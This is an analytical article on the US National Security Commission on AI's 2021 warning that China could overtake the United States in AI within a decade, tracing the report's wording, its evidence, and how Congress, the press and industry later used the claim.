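# The National Security Commission on AI's 2021 warning that China could overtake the United States in AI

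## What the Commission wrote

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary advisory body that the US Congress created in 2018 to study what advances in artificial intelligence meant for American security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. NSCAI's 756-page *Final Report* went to Congress and the President in March 2021. In one sentence of the executive summary, the Commission warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's leader in AI within ten years if current trends continued. That period ends in early 2031, and a little more than half of it has passed as of the end of 2026.

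The commissioners made related claims elsewhere in the report, some weaker than that sentence and at least one stronger. Someone who cites "the Commission's forecast" could mean any of them.

### The Commission and its report

Congress set up the Commission through Section 1051 of the fiscal year 2019 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US defense policy. According to organizational papers from NSCAI (2020), its assigned topics included workforce, research funding, data standards, ethics, and the risk that military AI might escalate a conflict. Two other topics bear directly on the warning. They were American competitiveness in AI and how the United States could "maintain a technological advantage", wording that implies the country already had a lead.

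The 15 members were technologists, executives, academics and former officials, including senior people from Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Twelve were appointed by the Republican and Democratic leaders of six congressional committees. NSCAI's published list omits who appointed Ken Ford, but Inside Defense reports that it was Senator Bill Nelson.

| Committee | Republican's choice | Democrat's choice |
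|---|---|---|
| House Armed Services | Eric Schmidt (Mac Thornberry) | Eric Horvitz (Adam Smith) |
| Senate Armed Services | Katharina McFarland (Jim Inhofe) | Robert Work (Jack Reed) |
| House Intelligence | Safra Catz (Devin Nunes) | Steve Chien (Adam Schiff) |
| Senate Intelligence | Jason Matheny (Richard Burr) | Chris Darby (Mark Warner) |
| House Energy and Commerce | Andy Jassy (Greg Walden) | Mignon Clyburn (Frank Pallone) |
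| Senate Commerce | José-Marie Griffiths (John Thune) | Ken Ford (Bill Nelson) |

The executive branch filled the other three seats. Defense Secretary James Mattis nominated William Mark and Andrew Moore, and Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross nominated Gilman Louie.

The Commission began work in spring 2019. Its final report was originally due in October 2020, but that month it delivered another interim report instead. The commissioners approved the final text by vote at a public meeting on 1 March 2021, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021), and NSCAI's *Preface* says that all 15 reached consensus on it. The Commission had produced five reports, by ExecutiveGov's count, when it dissolved on 1 October 2021.

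The Commission did much of this work in public, partly under legal pressure. In *EPIC v AI Commission* (2020), a federal court ruled for the Electronic Privacy Information Center on its claims under the law that governs federal advisory committees. The Commission held five public plenary sessions and posted more than 700 pages of draft material for comment. Anyone can therefore compare the January 2021 wording with the March wording.

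The Final Report has two parts of eight chapters each. Part I, "Defending America in the AI Era", covers threats, the armed forces, intelligence, government staffing and civil liberties. Part II, "Winning the Technology Competition", covers the rivalry with China, talent, research money, intellectual property, chips, export controls and alliances. The "Blueprints for Action" that follow give detailed steps for departments and agencies.

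### The warning, clause by clause

The warning appears on the first page of the executive summary. The commissioners start from two "convictions". One is that AI is "world altering". The other is that AI widens a window of vulnerability that the United States had already entered, with its technological predominance under threat for the first time since the Second World War. They then write that "China possesses the might, talent, and ambition to surpass the United States as the ..."

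The main verb is "possesses", so read strictly, the sentence means that China in 2021 had the means and the desire to overtake the United States. It gives no odds of that happening, and the statement about China's means might still have been true even if China fails to overtake the United States by 2031. But the engineers and money a country has today don't depend on next year's trends, so the condition about trends makes sense only if it applies to the overtaking. Most readers will understandably take the sentence as a forecast.

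The executive summary does not define "the world's leader in AI." The commissioners meant something much wider than the country with the best large language models, which is how a reader in 2026 may understand the phrase. The law that created the Commission defined AI broadly enough to include almost any system that learns from data or handles tasks requiring human-like perception or planning, and the January draft describes AI as a stack of six elements: talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications and integration. One country could lead in applications while another led in hardware, and the warning contains no rule for combining the elements into an overall ranking. It does presuppose that the United States was the leader in 2021.

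The time limit is clearer. The Commission wrote "in the next decade" in March 2021, so the warning covers China overtaking the United States at any point before March 2031. The sentence gives no milestones, such as how close China should be by 2026.

The condition is the hardest part to apply, because the commissioners did not list the trends they meant. They point to one in the next paragraph of the summary, where they write that the US government "is not organizing or investing to win the technology competition". Chinese progress is presumably another. If Washington changed course, or if China's growth in AI slowed independently, the warning would no longer apply. A China still in second place in 2031 would therefore not show by itself whether the Commission had been right or wrong. Such a condition is normal in a warning from a body whose purpose was to get policy changed.

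### Weaker and stronger versions

The boldest version of the warning is in the report's introduction, where the commissioners wrote that without action the United States "will likely lose its leadership position". In ordinary use, "likely" means more probable than not. The condition is also narrower than the one in the executive summary, because it covers only what the United States does, not trends in general.

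Chapter 9 is more cautious. In its online summary, NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the commissioners acknowledged that the leading indexes of AI progress "generally place the United States ahead of China", though with the gap closing quickly. They gave China "a reasonable chance" of overtaking in the coming decade, and attached no condition to the forecast in that sentence. On any natural reading, this is a lower probability than "likely", since people speak of a reasonable chance when they mean one in three. The forecast is also about becoming "the leading center of AI innovation", which points to research and new products more than to military use or to how widely a society adopts the technology.

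Schmidt and Work made a weaker claim in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*. They wrote, "We take seriously China's ambition to surpass the United States." Their phrase "within a decade" describes when China's leaders wanted to do this, so the claim would remain true even if China never came close. They also assessed the present, calling China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications."

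The report makes claims about China's capacity to overtake the United States in AI, its ambition to do so, and, with two different probabilities, how likely it is to succeed. China could have both the capacity and the ambition and still be more likely to fail than succeed. Published plans and speeches are good evidence of ambition, and counts of researchers, money and computing power are evidence of capacity. Estimating a probability requires both kinds of evidence and a judgment about how the United States will respond, which plans and counts can't provide. The claims in the introduction and Chapter 9 are forecasts. The executive summary's sentence is worded as a claim about capacity but, like a forecast, includes a deadline.

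In the executive summary, NSCAI made a separate claim about the armed forces, with the same time limit. It wrote that the US military's "competitive military-technical advantage could be lost within the next decade" if the forces did not speed up their adoption of AI. That sentence doesn't mention a rival, and the remedy lies within the Pentagon, which would need shared digital infrastructure, trained staff, faster purchasing and new ways of fighting. The United States could have the best AI laboratories in the world and still lose this advantage by failing to use what they make. The commissioners plainly thought this was a real danger. Schmidt and Work called the government "a long way from being 'AI-ready'" and reported that the business leaders on the Commission were most frustrated by its slowness, because they knew large institutions could adopt AI.

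### From the January draft to the March text

Most of the warning's wording is older than the executive summary. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), which the Commission released in January of that year, has no executive summary in its table of contents. The words "might, talent, and ambition" appear in its introduction, where the Commission wrote that China had them "to challenge America's technological leadership, military superiority, and its broader position in the world". This is a milder claim than saying China could surpass the United States, and it covers more than AI.

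Five pages later, in the overview of Part II, the Commission made a separate claim, that China "could surpass the United States as the world's AI superpower" within a decade. It presented this only as a possibility, with a footnote citing an index of national AI strength.

The March sentence appears to combine the two. It takes "might", "talent" and "ambition" from one and the references to overtaking and to a decade from the other, with "superpower" softened to "leader". This is an inference from the wording, but the surrounding text supports it. In the draft, the sentence about might, talent and ambition is followed by one about Russian and Chinese cyber attacks and disinformation, and then by one about the pandemic and climate change. The executive summary covers the same subjects in the same order, often in the same words, but the new sentence about surpassing the United States replaces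 the one about challenging it. Combining the two sentences would also explain why "possesses" fits awkwardly with "if current trends do not change".

The March wording replaced "challenge" with "surpass" and dropped "could", which makes the claim sound firmer. But it also qualified the claim with a condition about trends, which neither January sentence has.

The leadership claim was being confused with the military claim even before the final vote. In *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, a review of the draft for *Arms Control Today*, Klare (2021) took the "could surpass" sentence as a warning about mastery of AI for military purposes. In the draft, that sentence appears in a passage about competition beyond defense, in fields such as health care and food production.

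### What the Commission asked for

The Commission issued the warning in support of a large program. At the top of that program, it wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, chaired by the Vice President and run day to day by a new presidential assistant. The council would write a national technology strategy and settle conflicts among security, economic and scientific priorities, which the Commission thought no existing office had the standing to settle.

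The Commission asked the government to double its non-defense spending on AI research every year, from about $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. It also wanted a new National Technology Foundation, three times as many national AI research institutes, and a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers outside the biggest companies. Schmidt and Work described $40 billion for federal AI research as "a modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow.

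The commissioners considered the shortage of skilled people the greatest obstacle to making the defense and intelligence agencies ready for AI by 2025, their target date. They proposed a Digital Service Academy to train government technologists, a civilian reserve corps to bring in outside experts, thousands of fellowships for students, and easier access to visas and green cards for highly skilled immigrants.

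The Commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chip hardware. The United States no longer made the most advanced chips. Schmidt and Work noted that the vast majority came from a single plant 110 miles across the water from China, and estimated that reviving American production would cost perhaps $35 billion. Besides subsidies, the Commission wanted tighter export controls, especially on the machines that make advanced chips, and urged Washington to coordinate them with allies. It also called for closer screening of foreign investment and visiting researchers.

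The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. But they wanted the United States to declare publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

The executive summary describes a "race" to develop AI that the United States must "win". Chapter 9 gives more attention to the ties between the two countries. NSCAI wrote that American and Chinese researchers, investors and suppliers depended on one another in ways that were "often mutually beneficial", and that dramatic steps to cut those ties could harm Americans. The commissioners held that the United States could compete without ending joint AI research or all trade in technology, and they recommended "targeted disentanglement" in the sectors that mattered most for security. They saw a problem with their own chip policy, because controls might close markets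 that American chip firms relied on for sales. They also asked for a regular high-level dialogue with China on science and technology, where the two governments could work together on problems such as climate change and disaster relief and raise their complaints about particular uses of AI.

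## The evidence behind the forecast

The executive summary, where the warning appears, has no footnotes. The January 2021 draft has many, but they trace back to a few sources. NSCAI cited only the Global AI Index for the claim that China "could surpass" the United States within a decade. The news company Tortoise Media released this ranking of countries in December 2019. For the claim that China was already a peer in some areas of AI, NSCAI cited *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, an August 2020 Belfer Center essay by Eric Schmidt, the Commission's chair, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison.

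In Chapter 9 of the draft, the commissioners cited three sources for their view that China had "a reasonable chance" of overtaking the United States: a CNBC news story, the Allison–Schmidt essay again, and a magazine article about a projection of research trends by the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. Allison and Schmidt had used the same projection in their essay, so the three citations provide less evidence than they appear to. The essay also can't count as outside confirmation because Schmidt served on the commission, though the footnotes name him openly.

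The full Chapter 9 of March 2021 probably kept these notes. NSCAI's online summary of the chapter repeats the sentences about the closing gap and China's chances without notes. Further down the page, a stray "25" is attached to another footnote number, next to a sentence about the use of AI for authoritarian ends. The note to that sentence is the 25th in the chapter's January draft, so the web editors seem to have shortened a final text whose notes were still in the draft's order. The Commission could still have replaced some of the sources.

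### The Tortoise index

The Global AI Index ranked 54 countries on about 150 indicators, grouped under talent, infrastructure, operating environment, research, development, government strategy and commercial ventures. Its director, Alexandra Mousavizadeh, explained the method in an interview with Zicari (2020), *On The Global AI Index. Interview with Alexandra Mousavizadeh*. The index measured "capacity", meaning a country's ability to produce and sustain AI now and in the future, not how well its AI systems worked.

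Talent, research and investment carried the most weight in the index. Mousavizadeh's team counted data scientists using GitHub, Stack Overflow, Kaggle and LinkedIn. These are all American sites, so the count may have missed many Chinese engineers. The team estimated the 4.5% of values that were missing. Mousavizadeh acknowledged that the weights were subjective, though in the team's tests they mattered much less than the underlying data. She also advised caution in interpreting any index of this kind. She planned to add more data on chip designs and on trade in computing hardware to later editions.

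In *Second-place China to overtake the US in global AI race*, a South China Morning Post report from the week of the launch, Zhang wrote that the United States scored 100 and China 58.3. The American score was about 1.7 times China's, though Mousavizadeh and Zhang both described it as almost twice as high. Zhang reported as a finding of the index that China, on its current trajectory, would overtake the United States in five to ten years. Mousavizadeh attributed the forecast to unnamed "experts".

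This was the first edition of Tortoise's index, so there was no earlier overall score from which to calculate a growth rate, although Tortoise had two-year trends for some measures, such as code contributions and research papers. The only source the Commission cited for its claim that China "could surpass" the United States was a ranking that put the United States far ahead, published with a forecast from unnamed experts.

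China's score would have to grow faster than the American score for the forecast to come true. Let R be the American score divided by China's, and let g be China's yearly growth advantage, so that R shrinks by a factor of 1 + g each year. China draws level after ln R / ln(1 + g) years. With the actual scores, R is 1.72, so China would need an advantage of 5.5% a year to catch up in ten years, or 11.4% to catch up in five. If American capacity grew by 10% a year, for example, Chinese capacity would have to grow by about 16% a year to catch up in ten years.

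China would have to sustain that advantage for the whole period. The table uses the index's actual scores to illustrate what happens if the advantage shrinks.

| China's growth advantage in the first year | Advantage stays constant | Advantage shrinks by a tenth each year | Advantage shrinks by a quarter each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | Level in 5 years | Level in 6 to 7 years | Never level; China stalls at about 91% of the US score |
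| 5.5% | Level in 10 years | Level in more than 40 years | Never level; China stalls at about 73% of the US score |

A country that starts far behind can grow quickly by adopting what others have already worked out, but its growth advantage often shrinks as it catches up because it has less left to adopt. Anyone who forecasts "on current growth" is assuming that this won't happen.

### The case Schmidt and Allison made

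Allison and Schmidt offered far more detail. They called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and national security applications of AI, a stronger claim than the Commission ever made. The commissioners wrote in the January draft that China was a peer in "some areas", and Schmidt and Work raised this to "many areas" in the opening letter of the final report. In their essay, Allison and Schmidt expected that if nothing changed, the United States would keep a narrow lead for five years, after which China would catch up and quickly pass it.

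Allison and Schmidt began with products already in use. WeChat Pay, the payment service of the Chinese company Tencent, had 900 million users in China, while Apple Pay had 22 million in the United States. Chinese consumers made $19 trillion of mobile payments in 2018, while Americans made less than $1 trillion. Allison and Schmidt thought these payments mattered because AI systems could learn from the payment records to judge things like whether a borrower would repay.

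In face recognition, Chinese teams took the top five places in a 2018 test run by the US government's standards institute. China's government had given four leading firms access to a database of more than 1.4 billion photographs of citizens. Allison and Schmidt thought the United States had essentially conceded this field because of privacy concerns. In speech recognition, the Chinese company iFlytek had 700 million users, almost twice as many as Apple's Siri, and regularly beat American teams in contests held in English. The Chinese company DJI had 70% of the world market for commercial drones.

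The rest of the evidence was about patents and graduates. China filed 2.5 times as many AI patents as the United States in 2018. Each year it produced 1.3 million graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, compared with 300,000 in the United States, and 185,000 computer scientists, compared with 65,000.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. China had about four times America's population, so it was producing fewer computer scientists per person. The total matters more for building a national industry, but it doesn't show how many of those graduates could do leading research. Allison and Schmidt also wrote that China had 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and the United States 116. They left out that the United States kept its advantage in performance, which was in the headline of the announcement they cited. They wrote that Chinese startups received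 half of all venture capital invested in AI in 2018, but the article they cited is dated February 2017. Their source for the claim that Chinese face-recognition firms had a million times more images than American ones was an unnamed venture capitalist.

The commission's evidence on research came from the Allen Institute. In March 2019, the institute's researchers reported that China had already passed the United States in the number of AI papers published. According to The Star's *Researchers* (2019), they considered many of these papers medium or low quality. They therefore compared the most-cited papers, and projected that China would overtake the United States in the most-cited half of papers in 2019, the top 10% in 2020, and the top 1% by 2025.

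This is better evidence than a count of papers, because it gives some weight to quality. But the last and most important step depended on the trend continuing for six more years. The institute wrote cautiously in its headline that China "may" overtake the United States. Allison and Schmidt wrote that the United States "will fall to second" by 2025, adding in parentheses that China was still behind in breakthrough papers.

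### Two assumptions

Allison and Schmidt wrote that in AI "brain power matters more than computing power." If they were right, China's huge number of graduates is a strong reason to expect it to lead. If they were wrong, their essay's prediction that the United States would stay ahead in advanced chips for the next decade is a good reason to expect the opposite.

In its January draft, NSCAI ranked talent as the most essential ingredient of AI, since people create and manage all the others. But talent alone wasn't enough, as the commissioners also wrote that the computing power and data needed for cutting-edge research were making it harder for universities and smaller companies to compete.

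The other assumption was about whether progress in the 2020s would come mainly from applying known methods across the economy or from breakthroughs like the invention of deep learning. Allison and Schmidt argued that the first would favor China, because success would depend on having a lot of good data, and China had more data and more workers to clean it. Breakthroughs would favor the United States, they argued, because half of the field's "superstars" worked for American companies, which could recruit from the whole world. China drew almost entirely on its own population, and only about 1,000 foreign-born people had become Chinese citizens the year before.

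The Commission's draft also emphasizes implementation. The commissioners expected many of AI's most important effects to come from finding uses for existing algorithms, some of them more than ten years old. That was a reasonable view in 2021, but it fits badly with the forecast in Chapter 9, which is about China becoming the leading center of AI *innovation*. Allison and Schmidt had warned that China could overtake the United States in *applying* AI, and their argument from data supports that kind of forecast. They thought the United States had advantages in innovation that China couldn't match.

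Even for applications, more data is not always better. Payment records help a lender assess borrowers, but they are no use for training a drone to fly. The need for data could also fall. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had played millions of games against itself, far more than any human needs to become good. A country that discovered how to make machines learn from fewer examples might gain a bigger advantage than a country with more data.

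### Where the ten years came from

The idea that China might win an AI contest by about 2030 first came from Beijing. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It called for China's AI industry to be in line with those of the most advanced countries by 2020, and for China to reach a world-leading level in some fields by 2025 and become the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also set a goal of a domestic AI industry worth about $147 billion by 2030, according to Dai, in *China's AI research quickly catching up to US in this new metric*.

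Schmidt soon adopted these dates, saying at a Washington conference in November 2017 that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, be better by 2025, and dominate the AI industries by 2030. Each prediction went further than the Chinese government's target for that year. The government hoped to lead in some fields by 2025, whereas Schmidt said China would be better overall. Its target for 2030 was to be a "primary center" of innovation, which a country can be without dominating the AI industries.

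By August 2020, Schmidt and Allison expected the United States to stay narrowly ahead until about 2025. Schmidt had therefore hardly changed his date for China to overtake the United States, although the plan's first deadline had arrived and he still thought the United States was ahead. The following March, Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) still put the American lead at "just a few years".

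The Commission's deadline of early 2031 is later than any date given by the experts Mousavizadeh mentioned, who expected China to pass the United States between late 2024 and late 2029. The commissioners may have been allowing for slower progress or may have preferred a round number. Their wording in Chapter 9, "the leading center of AI innovation", is close to that of Beijing's target for 2030, and in the draft they cited the Chinese plan as evidence of China's determination to lead.

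The target in China's plan is weak evidence that the country would succeed on time, because it was not an independent estimate. The plan did give China a reason to grow faster, however. Allison and Schmidt described Chinese cities competing to meet national goals by installing road sensors and cameras, which would produce more data for AI.

### What other analysts made of the indicators

Researchers, including some at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), were questioning this kind of scorekeeping before the Commission finished its work. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, was one of the commissioners. Imbrie, Kania and Laskai wrote in *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* that there was "no one formula" for deciding who was winning. They saw distinct American strengths in top talent and research but warned against taking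 the country's position for granted.

Imbrie and colleagues were also skeptical about money as a measure. They thought the Chinese government's policy of putting billions into AI might work despite some waste, but it could also distort the market, and the high valuations of Chinese AI startups might be signs of a bubble. Allison and Schmidt had treated such valuations as evidence of China's strength, describing SenseTime, a face-recognition company, as the most valuable AI startup in the world.

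Papers and patents drew a similar objection. In February 2021, less than two weeks before the Commission approved its report, several Chinese researchers wrote in *Harvard Business Review* that China's output of both was rising rapidly, but that "truly original ideas and breakthrough technologies are lacking," a passage CSET later quoted. A patent count can rise because an office approves weak applications or because officials reward companies for filing them.

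Allison and Schmidt had accepted much of this in advance. They told readers to take raw patent numbers "with a grain of salt", and they acknowledged the American lead in breakthrough research. But they argued that China was improving on nearly every measure and would not need the breakthroughs if implementation mattered most that decade. Stanford HAI's *AI Report Competition Grows Between China and US* supports part of their argument. It reports that the AI Index, an annual collection of data from Stanford University, showed that the two countries had become peers in AI research. This makes it hard to dismiss China's progress as a product of bad patents. However, equality in research is still some way short of overtaking, and their argument depends heavily on the assumption about implementation.

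China's dependence on foreign chips was a more serious problem for the forecast. Allison and Schmidt replied that China's top supercomputer already ran entirely on Chinese-made processors, but one machine is little evidence that a whole industry could do without imports. The commissioners made a better argument, that the United States depended on foreign factories too. In the draft, NSCAI cited a Defense Department estimate that only 8% of chip manufacturing would be in the United States by 2022, down from 40% in the 1990s. A crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced chips were made, could remove much of the American advantage in computing. Without such a crisis, American companies could keep buying the best chips, while China's access depended partly on US policy.

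## How the warning was used in Congress and in arguments for an AI race

On 12 March 2021, eleven days after the Commission approved its report, four of its members presented it to a joint hearing of two House subcommittees, one from the Armed Services Committee and one from the Oversight Committee. *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021) repeated the warning word for word, including the condition about current trends. Schmidt and Work appeared with Mignon Clyburn, a former communications regulator, and Gilman Louie, a venture capitalist.

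None of the four used the sentence in their opening remarks, but two members of Congress restated it, according to the hearing transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

### The March 2021 hearing

Stephen Lynch, the Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the Oversight subcommittee, quoted the sentence almost exactly. He paraphrased its condition as "Absent shifting trends" and put it first, without changing the meaning.

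Elise Stefanik of New York, the senior Republican on the Armed Services subcommittee, changed the warning more. She said China "will surpass the United States in AI leadership" if Americans fail to invest and to organize the whole government around AI. She kept a condition but changed the claim from what China could do to what it would do. She left out the word "likely", which appears in even the Final Report's boldest version of the warning, in its introduction. She also said the report had concluded that China would achieve superiority within a decade unless the United States solved its problems by 2025. The Commission had set 2025 as the date for making defense and intelligence agencies ready for AI, not as the deadline for stopping China.

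The commissioners were not consistent either. When Mike Rogers, an Alabama Republican, asked whether China was leading, Schmidt answered that the United States was "a little bit ahead but not very much" and could lose its lead within a few years. The timeframe in the warning was ten years. In February he had told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the United States was "one or two years ahead of China, not five or 10", according to Competition Policy International's *Former Google Exec Warns Of China's Tech Advances* (2021).

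Louie told the House members that the Chinese knew they could not compete with the top 1% of American AI talent, and that their strategy was to apply what Americans discovered. If he was right, China might well come to lead in using AI, but Chapter 9's forecast that it could become the leading center of AI innovation looks much less likely.

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, suggested that the United States invest in AI that learns from fewer examples, because China would have a huge advantage in data. Schmidt agreed, and expected data to become less important eventually. Seven months earlier, he and Graham Allison had cited China's data as a main reason to expect China to catch up.

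No member asked the commissioners how they reached the forecast. Most questions were about recruiting, visas and military purchasing. Work mentioned a classified annex summarizing what American intelligence knew or believed about competitors' use of AI, so the Commission may have had evidence that outsiders can't check. Rick Larsen, a Washington Democrat, came closest to skepticism. He pointed out that China would probably announce in 2030 that it was leading, whether or not it was, and asked why the United States didn't simply declare that it would lead by 2029.

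### Bills and later hearings

Congress made more use of the Commission's recommendations than of its forecast. In 2021 Senators Martin Heinrich and Rob Portman announced two bills to carry out parts of the Final Report, on subjects such as military training in AI and recruiting technologists. *Heinrich, Portman Announce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Bills*, the announcement from Heinrich's office, does not quote the warning. In June 2022 other lawmakers proposed a White House technology council, which the Commission had recommended. *Lawmakers propose technology competitiveness council to champion US innovation* (Defense News, 2022) described their bill as a response to the report.

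Two later documents draw just as clearly on the Commission's work. *Written Statement of Senator Rob Portman* (2023) credited the Commission with the idea of a national pool of computing power for researchers. In May 2024, four senators who had been leading the chamber's work on AI policy urged Congress to reach $32 billion a year for non-defense AI as soon as possible, and they named the Commission as the source of that figure in the Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

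It is harder to show that the warning changed anyone's mind. The law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Technology, artificial intelligence in focus for the Biden Administration* quotes the sentence in full. But it also reports that on 23 February, a week before the commissioners voted, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer had announced a bill to out-compete China and keep the United States "No. 1 in AI".

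Later speakers based their claims about China on other sources. Portman's date of 2030 was the Chinese government's target. Tarun Chhabra, who had advised the Biden White House on technology, relied on an April 2025 speech by Xi Jinping when he told senators that China was trying to catch up and overtake the United States. Chhabra (2025) also stressed that China's leaders knew where they were behind.

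By 2025 the goal of the race had also changed for many speakers, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, or to superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) reported that a different advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, asked Congress for a project on the scale of the wartime Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. In Broadband Breakfast's *Schmidt Warns Congress* (2025), Schmidt says of superintelligence, "We need to get there first." In 2021 he and his fellow commissioners had warned about leadership in a much broader field, which included face recognition and logistics.

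The table sorts some of these statements by how closely they follow the warning. They are examples from a large record, so they can't show whether members of Congress stopped quoting the sentence after 2021.

| Date | Speaker and setting | Relation to the warning | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Schmidt, Work, Clyburn and Louie, joint House hearing | Exact quotation | The Commission's whole program |
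| March 2021 | Stephen Lynch, same hearing | Near-exact quotation, with the condition reworded | A Digital Service Academy and other recommendations |
| March 2021 | Elise Stefanik, same hearing | Paraphrase that keeps a condition but says "will surpass" | Defense investment and technical staff |
| June 2022 | Don Bacon, statement on the council bill | Loose echo with no condition: "foreign actors attempt to surpass our nation" | A White House technology council |
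| December 2023 | Portman, Senate AI forum | Separate claim: China "intends to be" the dominant AI power by 2030 | Shared computing power for researchers |
| April 2025 | Schmidt, House Energy and Commerce Committee | Separate claim about superintelligence | More energy and American chipmaking |
| December 2025 | Chhabra, Senate Foreign Relations Committee | Separate claim: China wants to "catch up and surpass us" | A sober view of China's ambitions |

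John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, opened a June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) by telling members that they were "in a new Cold War" with AI at its center. He also said that the United States was ahead in talent, research and infrastructure. The Commission had started from roughly the same assessment four years earlier.

### Headlines and a case of mistaken identity

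The press began altering the claim within a day of the vote. Axios quoted the warning in full, but under the headline "China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns". The headline kept only the part of the condition about money, and it replaced "surpass" with "dominate", which is a stronger claim because a country can lead narrowly without dominating.

GovCIO Media's *NSCAI Report* dropped the condition and added Russia, describing the United States as at risk of falling behind because of advances by both countries. MeriTalk reported from the March hearing that the Commission had found the country needed to invest more than $200 billion "to win the AI race". The Washington Times (2021) used the mildest version, Schmidt and Work's line about taking China's ambition seriously, but set it beside its own warning about getting left behind "in China's dust".

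Other coverage followed Chapter 9 more closely. Klein's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China* led with the Commission's advice to compete without fully separating the two countries' research and business.

The worst mistake came later, when Asia Times attributed a private group's report to the Commission. Schmidt founded the group, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), in October 2021, within days of the Commission's dissolution. Much of the Commission's staff joined him, including its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari. In September 2022 SCSP published *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, which Asia Times credited to "the congressionally-mandated" NSCAI, although the Commission had dissolved almost a year earlier. This gave a privately funded report the standing of an official one. It was also unfair to the Commission, because the same article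 criticized "the NSCAI report" for overplaying the struggle between democracy and autocracy.

The columnist David Ignatius correctly credited the work to SCSP and noted that Schmidt had paid for it. His column, *What If the United States Loses the AI Race Against China?*, quoted SCSP as writing that without targeted action the United States was "unlikely to close the growing technology gaps with China". This goes beyond anything the Commission wrote about AI, because it implies that the United States was already behind, whereas the Commission had put it ahead, with China approaching. Some of the difference arises because SCSP was writing about a range of technologies, including 5G, where Schmidt had told the House hearing that China was perhaps ten times ahead. But Ignatius took it as a message about AI, and opened his column by saying that the country was losing the AI race.

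Mac Thornberry, the former congressman who had appointed Schmidt to the Commission, was one of SCSP's advisers. He told Ignatius, "If we continue on the current path, we lose." Ignatius was less sure, and concluded that it was "hard to say" whether America was losing.

### One race, opposite policies

Americans were describing AI as a race with China before the Commission existed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history from 2026, dates the idea to 2017, when China published its plan to lead in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on face recognition would let Chinese companies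 get ahead.

Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and that the country quickest to build new technology into its armed forces would win. Scale had a $249 million Pentagon deal dating from 2022. In January 2025, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War."

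That summer the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, whose first line describes the United States as being in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan called for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of data centers and more government purchasing of AI, especially by the Pentagon. The Commission had also wanted the Pentagon to buy more commercial AI, but this is weak evidence that it influenced the plan, because companies such as Scale were lobbying for the same thing.

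People who saw AI as a race disagreed about how to win it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wanted tighter export controls on chips because China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, similarly defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack".

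Amodei measured victory by who builds the most powerful AI first, and Sacks by whose technology most of the world uses. Selling chips to China might therefore help the United States win by Sacks's measure but lose by Amodei's. The Commission's phrase "the world's leader in AI" fits both measures, so it doesn't settle the argument. Both camps have also used the Action Plan. WGMD's *Senators Coons and Cotton Lead Bipartisan Push to Protect U.S. Dominance* describes a resolution that cites the plan's directive to win the race as a reason to deny China advanced chips. In June 2026 David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, made a similar case to the Senate Banking Committee. His *AI and the American Dream* (2026) called export controls important for preserving America's technological, economic and security advantages.

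Opponents of regulation used the race as an argument more consistently. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models. The website told voters that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. A 2025 Senate Commerce Committee document starts from the premise that the country "must beat China in the AI race" and offers a choice between entrepreneurial freedom and European "command-and-control". The Commission, which had not presented this choice, wanted the government to spend and organize far more and asked for oversight of the government's own uses of AI.

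Transformer credits the Commission with lasting influence on policy and personnel. The claim about personnel rests on a WIRED report that traced the October 2022 chip controls to a small group of officials. Only one of those named, Jason Matheny, had served with the Commission, and he had also overlapped with the others at CSET. The policies match, since the Commission had recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, but CSET's influence could explain that equally well.

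### The critics and the replies

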